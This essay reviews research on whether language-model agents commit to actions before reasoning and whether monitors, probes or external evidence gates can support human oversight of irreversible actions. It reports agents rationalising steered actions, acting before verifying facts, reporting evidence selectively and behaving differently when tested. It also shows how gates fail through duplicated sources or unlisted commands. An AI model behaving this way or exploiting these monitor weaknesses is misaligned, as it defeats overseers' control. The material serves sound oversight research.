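*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a head start. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" or "discuss". The rest of the prompt contained role instructions, a tool description and a template for formatting a call. The model called the tool with an average probability of 85% when the wording was neutral, but the probability fell to 0.4% with an analysis verb such as "discuss". Removing the template almost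 eliminated calls, and keeping only the template pushed the probability close to 100% for both kinds of request. The prompt therefore makes a tool call the default, which the wording of the request can suppress.

This default differs somewhat from the starting bias of the DDM, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds regardless of later evidence. The analysis verb lowers the log-odds, calculated from the average probabilities, by about 7.3 when the prompt includes the tool description but only about 3.4 when it doesn't. Empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls, so the default also depends on there being a task.

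The main evidence for a decision made before reasoning comes from steering experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues. They steered the models with the difference in pre-reasoning activations between requests with and without a tool call, and report flipping 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, each from 100 requests.

| Model and requests | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
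|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Vectors taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

The written reasoning often justified the new choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't. When steered, it reasoned that the volume control must be the intended function and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning changed. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen on When2Call, and classified 53 of those as cases where Qwen had invented facts or user intentions. When steering suppressed a call, Qwen more often hedged at length and decided against the call.

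The experiment shows that sustained steering in this direction can change an action and lead the model to rationalise it. Because the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, the result doesn't establish that an unsteered model had already decided by then. In the DDM, a push at every moment changes the drift rate, and only a single push before the evidence arrives changes the starting point. Steering also flipped more of Qwen's choices with thinking on than with it off, as one might expect if the pushes add up over a longer text.

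In a cleaner intervention, Gong and colleagues used a vector to edit one layer at the last token of the prompt, which reversed the model's choice on all of their held-out coding requests. The same vector also worked in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it induced tool calls on 70% of the turns that would otherwise have been text replies. However, they had turned thinking off, so the model made its choice in the next token and later evidence could not change it.

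Neither study can therefore test for commitment by checking whether later evidence still changes the action. A decisive experiment would make one edit before the reasoning starts, then let the model reason undisturbed. It would also add a true and relevant fact at different points, such as that a playback tool had just become available, and record the model's final action. If the fact changes the action when it appears in the prompt but not when it appears early in the reasoning, the model had committed by that point in the reasoning.

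A simpler check, which needs no access to activations, is to repeat each request and count how often the model calls the tool. Every run of the same prompt has practically the same activations before the first reasoning token, so if the model calls the tool in seven runs out of ten, its state before reasoning can't have committed it to either choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probe would give all ten runs the same score. The probe could be highly accurate across different requests even if the model's choices varied a good deal between runs of the same request.

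### Changing course in a maze

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing commitment. In the study, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a maze on a small text grid. It reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens before each move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at up to 80 points per move and forced the agent to choose a direction.

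The agent had a clear starting bias toward moving right. When forced to choose before any reasoning, it gave "right" an average probability of 66% on the moves where it eventually went right. The corresponding figure for moves up or down was 14%. Moves to the right also settled earliest, 39% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 61% for moves down. Starting closer to one boundary would produce both results, although moves to the right may also have been easier.

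Otherwise, the agent's preferred direction was mostly unsettled at the start. It changed six times on average before it stopped changing, typically about halfway through the reasoning. An earlier study of the same model in similar mazes, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), predicted the next move from activations with 41.5% accuracy before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The tool-call results therefore don't generalise to every action. It is often obvious from a request whether a tool would help, but the agent has to work out a route.

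To test how firmly the agent held its preference, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. When the probability of the eventual move was below 70%, the forced choice always switched to the suggested direction. At 95% or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time, so an overseer could not have safely treated 95% confidence as a sign that the agent had committed. A neutral sentence changed the preference in fewer than 10% of cases.

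Even this test is incomplete, because the agent had to choose immediately after the inserted sentence. In mathematics, a planted wrong answer changed most forced answers but few final ones. The maze agent might also have recovered if it had continued reasoning. The inserted sentence also gave an opinion but no new facts about the maze.

Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the agent was from the activations of the last few reasoning tokens, but pushing those activations toward a particular move succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push. Replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from another decision had a much larger effect. When the agent was then forced to choose, it gave 60% to 67% probability to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and at most 17% to the move that matched the actual prompt. In this agent, much of the decision seems to depend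 on the written reasoning, which may be why editing a few activations had so little effect.

### Do similar runs mean that an agent has settled?

Another approach compares several runs of the same task. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a search agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions. At each step, they measured how similar the model's activations were across the runs of a question. They then checked whether the number of steps the agent took varied less when the activations were more similar.

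At step 4, the correlation between similarity and this variation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences between questions. Mehta and Datta found this value by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for the search. The same relationship appeared in two other models.

It is unclear how much of this similarity comes from the agent having settled on an action. Runs can be similar because they have reached the same decision or because they haven't diverged yet, as can paths in a drift-diffusion model.

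An even simpler explanation is that runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text in their context, and therefore similar activations. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted steadiness better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the link between activations and steadiness disappeared. That link had also been confined to easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on hard ones.

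Similarity also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.93 on questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer and 0.90 on questions it usually got right, and the two groups overlapped.

A monitor could still use partial runs to identify questions on which the agent was likely to behave erratically. With three runs per question, it reached an AUROC of 0.81. This figure appears to come from the easier version of the task, which compares the steadiest fifth of questions with the least steady fifth. With all ten runs, the same measure scored 0.97 on that version but 0.73 on the version that divides all the questions in half.

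Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle by adding an instruction at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy. Behaviour varied 28% less than with a filler text of the same length, but the improvement over the standard agent was smaller and not statistically significant after correction. Accuracy didn't improve, at 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither. The filler alone raised similarity from 0.92 to 0.98 without making behaviour steadier, so an overseer can't treat a rise in similarity as evidence that the agent has settled.

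### Longer tasks

On longer tasks, much of what looks like early prediction comes from some tasks being harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that labels every run of the second task risky, without looking at any of the runs, gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20. Within either task it scores 0.50, because it gives every run of that task the same risk.

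The same problem affects real monitors. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on activations from the first ten turns of two open-weight coding agents. When they compared successful and failed runs only within the same task, the average AUROC was about 0.51 for both agents. Prediction improved later in some runs. For a group of Llama agents, the AUROC of methods based on visible behaviour rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

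Stronger agents were harder to predict. Across 17 models, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, but this is a bad sign for supervising the most capable agents by this method. The researchers also estimated that, on one collection of tasks, a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs early allowed an agent to solve more tasks within a fixed token budget.

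Later evidence can also overturn a forecast based on the run itself. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a search agent would fail from simple features of its first search, such as how many words the question shared with the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.80 when the search tool was either reliable or misleading throughout, but fell to 0.52 when only the first result was misleading. The agent then did nearly as well as with a tool that worked from the start. A poor first step had predicted failure only because the later steps were usually poor too.

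### What the extra time is worth

A correct early prediction gives an overseer time to intervene. In the maze decisions where the agent's reasoning eventually stated the move outright, the forced choice settled a median of 523 tokens before that statement. A monitor that reads activations could use that interval to hold the action, request a second check or give the agent missing information. But nobody can tell at the time whether the agent's preference will change again. Even when Okcu and colleagues' agent gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it later changed its preference at least once in about 9% of cases.

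The warning may also cover only the next action. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured how much swapping an agent's plan for another changed its activations during household tasks in a text simulation. The effect was about a quarter as large at the second action as at the first. A reading taken when the agent makes its plan may therefore be of little use for predicting a deletion ten steps later, and the overseer would need to keep taking new readings.

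A correct prediction also doesn't mean that the agent has good grounds for the action. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as issuing refunds. These two models were right at least 94% of the time when they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, wait or be blocked. When they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take one action, they met every requirement in only 47% to 60% of cases. Across the models tested, agents often acted before they had established the necessary facts. For example, an agent might look up one charge on a customer's account and refund a different charge of the same amount. A probe could correctly predict that refund without revealing that the agent had never checked the charge it was about to refund.

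## What a threshold must satisfy to serve as a checkpoint for oversight

A probe might have predicted that mistaken refund early enough for someone to stop it, but its reading would have given them no reason to. Using an agent's decision threshold as a checkpoint is meant to provide both the time and the reason. An overseer would log the moment the agent's accumulated evidence crosses its threshold, then review the case or halt the agent before it acts. The argument for this has six premises:

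1. The agent has a threshold, so it acts when some measure of its evidence reaches a certain level.
2. The overseer can detect the crossing while the agent is still running.
3. The crossing causes the action.
4. A given reading means the same thing on different tasks and after retraining.
5. An agent that has crossed its threshold has enough evidence for the action.
6. There is enough time between the crossing and the action for someone to intervene.

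Some uses need only part of this list. An accident investigator can use a log even if nobody had time to intervene. An alarm that pauses the agent for human review doesn't require the agent to be well informed, because the reviewer will check the evidence. But an overseer who lets a deletion go ahead because the agent has crossed its threshold relies on the agent having enough evidence.

### Is there a threshold to read?

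To show that an agent has a threshold, an auditor would have to show that it acts at the same level of evidence each time, even when the order and strength of the evidence, the budget and the wording of the task vary. A threshold that falls over time would also count, if the auditor could measure how it falls. The agent has no such threshold if something irrelevant determines whether it acts or waits at the same level of evidence and the same point in the task.

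The search agents that kept querying a broken tool until their budget ran out come close to refuting the premise for those models. Zhang and colleagues also gave agents a backup search tool, so they could leave the broken one without giving up. Two Qwen3 models switched at the first useless result, which was sensible but didn't require accumulating evidence. Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. No unaided agent became noticeably more likely to leave the broken tool as useless results accumulated.

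A defender of the proposal could reply that developers can build a threshold into an agent, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their accumulator module. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a language model agent doing practical tasks. It is still a better reply than saying that every agent that can wait has a stopping hazard to measure. The hazard can rise because a deadline is close, so a high value shows only that the agent is likely to act soon.

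### Measuring the crossing in time

A monitor has to work on live runs, and its false alarms matter more when the action is rare. Suppose one run in 100 leads to a deletion, and a monitor catches 92% of those runs but also fires on 6% of the others. Over 1,000 runs, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 59 false ones. Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of one, a monitor that makes 20 independent checks will raise at least one in 64% of harmless runs.

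False alarms may be acceptable if each one causes only a short pause and a second program can do the checking. But a person who gets six false alarms for every real one may start approving them without reading.

An overseer can also detect the deletion much more simply, because the agent has to send a delete command and the software that carries out commands receives every one. An internal reading is worth having only if it gives an earlier warning than the command does, or provides information about the evidence behind the command.

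### Cause or by-product?

An experimenter could test whether crossing the supposed threshold causes the action by holding the measured quantity below it and changing nothing else. If crossing it does cause the action, the agent should keep waiting, and raising the threshold should make the agent collect more evidence before it acts. If the agent acts while the quantity is held below the threshold, the quantity is a by-product of the decision.

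The steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues come closest to this second test, but the steering acted like a shift in the starting point rather than a change in the threshold. The model also wasn't choosing when to stop.

As long as conditions stay the same, a by-product can still be a useful warning, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. In a new situation, the by-product may no longer track the decision. Training an agent against such a reading can also make the reading uninformative, because the agent can learn to keep it low while behaving as before.

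### The same reading on another task

To test whether a reading keeps its meaning, the auditor would calibrate it on one set of tasks, then apply it unchanged to other tasks and to the next version of the agent. If a level that corresponded to 99% accuracy on the first set corresponds to 80% on another, the reading has not kept its meaning. There are three reasons to expect this. The same total of raw evidence corresponds to lower accuracy on a harder problem, probes trained on one set of mathematics problems fired early on others, and networks trained with identical settings can learn different solutions.

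Recalibrating the reading after every change could work, but it takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crossing in 1,000 leads to a mistaken action, an auditor needs about 3,000 crossings without a mistake. They would need another 3,000 for each additional kind of task on which the reading might mean something different, and would have to repeat the tests for each new version of the agent.

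### Crossing without enough evidence

An agent whose boundary falls with time, or that has an urgency signal, can cross its threshold with weak evidence. To check for this, the auditor would group the crossings by elapsed time, remaining budget and type of task. Accuracy in every group should meet the standard that the owner's costs require, because a high overall average can hide a group of hurried deletions made on weak evidence.

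An agent can also be confident for good reasons and still lack the evidence that matters. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a Rubik's Cube one face at a time. It may reason perfectly about the visible face when the right move depends on a hidden one, and further reasoning will not reveal the hidden colours. Its internal reading could be high, and the overseer could not tell from it that the agent had never turned the cube.

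The best reply is to log the evidence as well as the threshold crossing. Liu and colleagues argue that an auditor can judge whether a step improved the basis for a decision only if the record includes the pending decision, the evidence before and after the step, and the change the agent expected. A list of tool calls is not enough because it doesn't show why the agent made each call. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends a similar record of every tool call with its arguments and output, so that a reviewer can check whether the evidence was sufficient.

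A good record would help a great deal, but it would also make the threshold less important, because a reviewer with all the evidence can judge whether the deletion is justified without knowing when the agent crossed its threshold.

### Time to intervene

The time between the crossing and the action must be long enough for the detector to register the crossing, the review to finish, and a stop signal to arrive. At 100 tokens per second, the maze agent's median lead of 523 tokens would last about five seconds. A program could hold the action in that time, but a person could not read through an access log. Some agents may leave no gap, because they settle on an action and send the command in the same step.

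When an action goes through software the owner controls, that software can hold the command until someone approves it, which gives reviewers as much time as they need. But this works for any agent, whether or not it has an internal threshold.

### A threshold imposed from outside

If software is going to hold the command anyway, developers can put the threshold there too. The agent investigates as it likes, but the software won't pass on an irreversible command until the evidence for it reaches a limit set by the owner. The enforced stopping rule for search agents worked on the same principle. For deleting a database, the procedure could go as follows:

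1. Define the hypotheses before the agent starts looking. Here they are "nothing uses this database" and "something still uses it".
2. Score each item of evidence by how much likelier it is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose past cases show that last month's access log is empty for 90% of unused databases and for 30% of those in use, some of which run only a quarterly job. An empty log then favours "unused" by 3 to 1, and a log with entries favours "in use" by 7 to 1.
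3. Add the logarithms of these ratios to the log-odds that the database was unused before the agent looked.
4. Set the limit from the costs of the two errors. If a wrongful deletion is 99 times as bad as leaving an unused database in place, the limit is 99 to 1.
5. When the total reaches the limit, log the time, the total, and every item with its source.
6. Pass the case to a person, and hold the command until they approve or refuse it.

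This is Wald's sequential test with a human review at the end. Several premises that were doubtful for an internal threshold are true here by design. The threshold exists because the owner wrote it down, the command cannot run below it, and the hold gives the reviewer time. Retraining the agent doesn't change the threshold, though it may change what evidence the agent finds. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* likewise treats acceptable risk as something to calibrate for each deployment, not as a constant supplied by the language model.

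Researchers have built systems with parts of this design. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent will stay within its safety rules. If the estimate falls below a preset level, the monitor can halt the agent, call for a person or trigger a new plan. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) puts a gate in front of six operations of an agent that responds to computer incidents. The gate blocked a destructive repair when approval was missing or stale. The demonstration had only four runs with a small model, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail. An evidence gate needs a similar expiry rule, since an access log that was empty last week may have entries today.

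An outside gate protects only against the actions on its list. An agent that can't delete a database might still overwrite every row with a command that nobody thought to list. Owners also have to make sure the agent has no other route to the database, such as a password left in a configuration file.

### Five copies of one source

The main weakness of the outside threshold is in how it adds up the evidence. Suppose the odds start even and every item the agent finds favours "unused" by 3 to 1. Four items give odds of 81 to 1, which is below the limit of 99 to 1. A fifth raises the odds to 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, and the software passes the case on as ready for deletion.

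Now suppose the five items are a wiki page, a support ticket, a dashboard label, a chat message and a readme file, and all repeat one entry in an old inventory, so the agent has found only one piece of evidence. The true odds are 3 to 1, which means one deletion in four would destroy a database that is still in use.

The next table can help the owner judge whether copying is rare enough to ignore. It gives the true odds after five favourable items for different prior probabilities that all five came from a single source. As in the access log example, each independent source is assumed to favour "unused" for 90% of unused databases and 30% of those in use.

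| Chance that all five share one source | True odds that the database is unused |
|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 |
| 1% | 110 to 1 |
| 5% | 35 to 1 |
| 10% | 19 to 1 |
| 100% | 3 to 1 |

To justify a limit of 99 to 1, the owner has to be nearly 99% sure that the items don't share a source. More items of the same kind don't help. With a 10% chance of copying, ten unanimous items give odds of only 13 to 1, which is lower than the odds from five. Ten independent sources would probably have disagreed at least once, so perfect agreement is a sign of copying.

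To fix this, the software should trace each item to its origin and give all items from the same origin a single score. It should give little weight to items it can't trace. The reviewer should also see the list of origins before the total, because "243 to 1" looks conclusive unless they already know that it comes from one inventory entry repeated five times and needs more checking.

### Evidence the agent chooses

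An agent that collects its own evidence can bias the sum by leaving results out, even if every item is independent. Suppose a database is in use and the agent checks 20 sources, each with a 30% chance of suggesting that it isn't. On average, six of them will. If the agent reports only those six, at 3 to 1 each, the total is 729 to 1 in favour of deletion. The 14 results it left out each favoured "in use" by 7 to 1 and would have far outweighed the other six.

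This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It may just summarise what it found in a way that supports the action it is about to take. The software should therefore take the results directly from the tools and count every one. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* follows a similar principle, since its gate relies on facts that the language model doesn't supply.

Choosing which cases to examine does not by itself invalidate an audit. As *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) recounts, Herman Chernoff extended Wald's theory in 1959 to decision makers who choose which experiment to run next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test for auditors who search for a model's failures. Its limit on false positives holds however the auditor picks the next case and whenever they decide to stop. But this kind of guarantee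 is lost if someone drops results after seeing them.

The scores also have to reflect how informative the agent's chosen sources are. A test server's access log may be empty whether or not the main database is in use, so an empty one is almost no evidence that the database is unused. If the software scores it at 3 to 1 like any other log, an agent that tends to check test servers will reach the limit having learned almost nothing. An owner could guard against this by requiring, whatever the total score, certain checks before any deletion, such as reading the main server's connection log.

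### Sequential tests on real agents

Two recent studies have run sequential tests of this general kind on language models. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) used Wald's test to decide when three models had debated a question long enough. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three debaters, scored their agreement from 0 to 1. The software converted each score into log-odds that the debate had usefully converged and added them up. The debate stopped when the total reached +2.94 or −2.94, which means odds of 19 to 1 for or against useful convergence and corresponds to target error rates of 5%. If the total reached neither limit, the debate ended after eight rounds.

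On a set of school mathematics problems, the debates stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds. Accuracy was 97%, compared with 99% for debates fixed at five rounds, which used about four times as many model calls. On the broad MMLU test, however, the agreement score contained almost no information about whether the agreed answer was right. The total hardly moved, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the eight-round cap.

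This would be the safer way for a gate to fail, because a total that never reaches the limit keeps the command on hold. Double-counted evidence is more dangerous because the total crosses the limit and looks just as certain as it would with independent evidence. Morandi also simulated debates in which each round's score was correlated with the last. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the rate of false "converged" verdicts rose from 1.5% to 6.5%, above the 5% target. Correlated scores are a mild form of the copying problem. Five exact copies raise the error rate in the database example from 0.4% to 25%.

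Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid the assumption that scores are independent. Their test flags agent runs that are likely to fail. A second model scores the run after each step, and the test then computes

M = P(all scores so far | the run will fail) / P(all scores so far | the run will succeed).

Because M compares whole sequences, it can account for scores that merely repeat one another, if these probabilities are estimated well. If the estimates were exact, flagging a run when M reached 20 would flag at most 5% of successful runs, however many times the software checked. This is because M is a martingale that starts at 1 in successful runs, so its average stays at 1. Since M is also never negative, it can reach 20 in at most one in 20 of those runs.

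In practice, the software has to estimate M from past runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the limit using the highest value M reached in each of a separate group of successful runs. They tested the method on six sets of questions. On one that required combining facts from several documents, they allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40%. The test caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Flagging a run whenever the raw score fell below a fixed level caught 84% of failing runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones.

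These figures improve on raw scores but are still far from what an owner would want before a deletion. The guarantee also covers the less serious error, because it limits how often the software interrupts a good run, and an owner worries more about bad runs that get through. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that users can swap the two hypotheses to control missed failures instead, but the software then has to learn its limit from failing runs. With their settings, a 5% guarantee needs at least 116 examples and a 1% guarantee needs 765. Few owners have records of 765 wrongful deletions, so most of the examples would have to come from simulations, and the guarantee would apply to real runs only if they resembled the simulated ones.

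A gate should also catch more mistakes than random blocking would, because blocking anything reduces the number of mistakes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a lightweight monitor that made an agent abstain when the record of its tool use looked faulty. In one live comparison, the agent abstained on 186 tasks, 100 of which it got wrong when run without the monitor. Picking 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Random variation between runs explained part of the shortfall, but there was no sign that the monitor was picking out the agent's mistakes. An owner can test a gate the same way, by checking whether it stops more bad commands than blocking the same number of commands at random.

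### Who can take the readings

An auditor needs the model's activations to read an internal threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, and white-box access includes all activations and weights. Outsiders usually have black-box access to the leading companies' models, and even that is at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators sometimes also see the chain of thought, but often can't examine activations. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), companies are becoming less open about their models as competition grows, with exceptions such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

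This is why most of the research on commitment inside language models uses open-weight models. An auditor can repeat those experiments, but can't check whether the results carry over to a closed model. A business that builds an agent on a rented closed model can't check this either. Only the model's developer could run an internal checkpoint on that agent, and everyone else would have to trust the developer's report of what the checkpoint measured.

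Several groups are pressing for outside evaluators to have more access to models. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that these evaluators need to see internals because models can recognise that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Such a model might have a cautious threshold in an audit and a lower one in deployment. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends common definitions of access levels and secure arrangements in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, so that developers' security concerns don't block safety evaluations.

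An outside threshold largely avoids this problem, because the gate and its log belong to whoever runs the agent. An auditor can read the hypotheses, the scores and the limit without access to the model. They can also test the gate, for example by planting five copies of one false document and checking whether the total crosses the limit.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or biometric identification, and others because they are part of a regulated product covered by Annex I. An agent that tidies up a company's databases would probably fall into neither group unless it worked in one of those areas.

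The law's rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, override it, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be kept aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not require anyone to measure a decision threshold or read activations.

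A gate that holds a command before it runs fits these duties well, because the database is still untouched when the person steps in. Stopping an agent halfway through a deletion could leave the database in a worse state than either finishing or not starting. The article requires something like a checkpoint in one case, remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a system's match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

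The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in operation. It does not specify a record of the evidence behind each action, so a provider could arguably comply with a list of tool calls without enough detail for the review described above. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

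As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management had appeared by then and that the rest were still in development.

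The same regulation lets the AI Office, the EU's own AI regulator, order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises directly and to explain them. The office can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help. The text doesn't mention activations, so we don't yet know whether the office will use these powers to let an outside auditor examine a closed model's internals.
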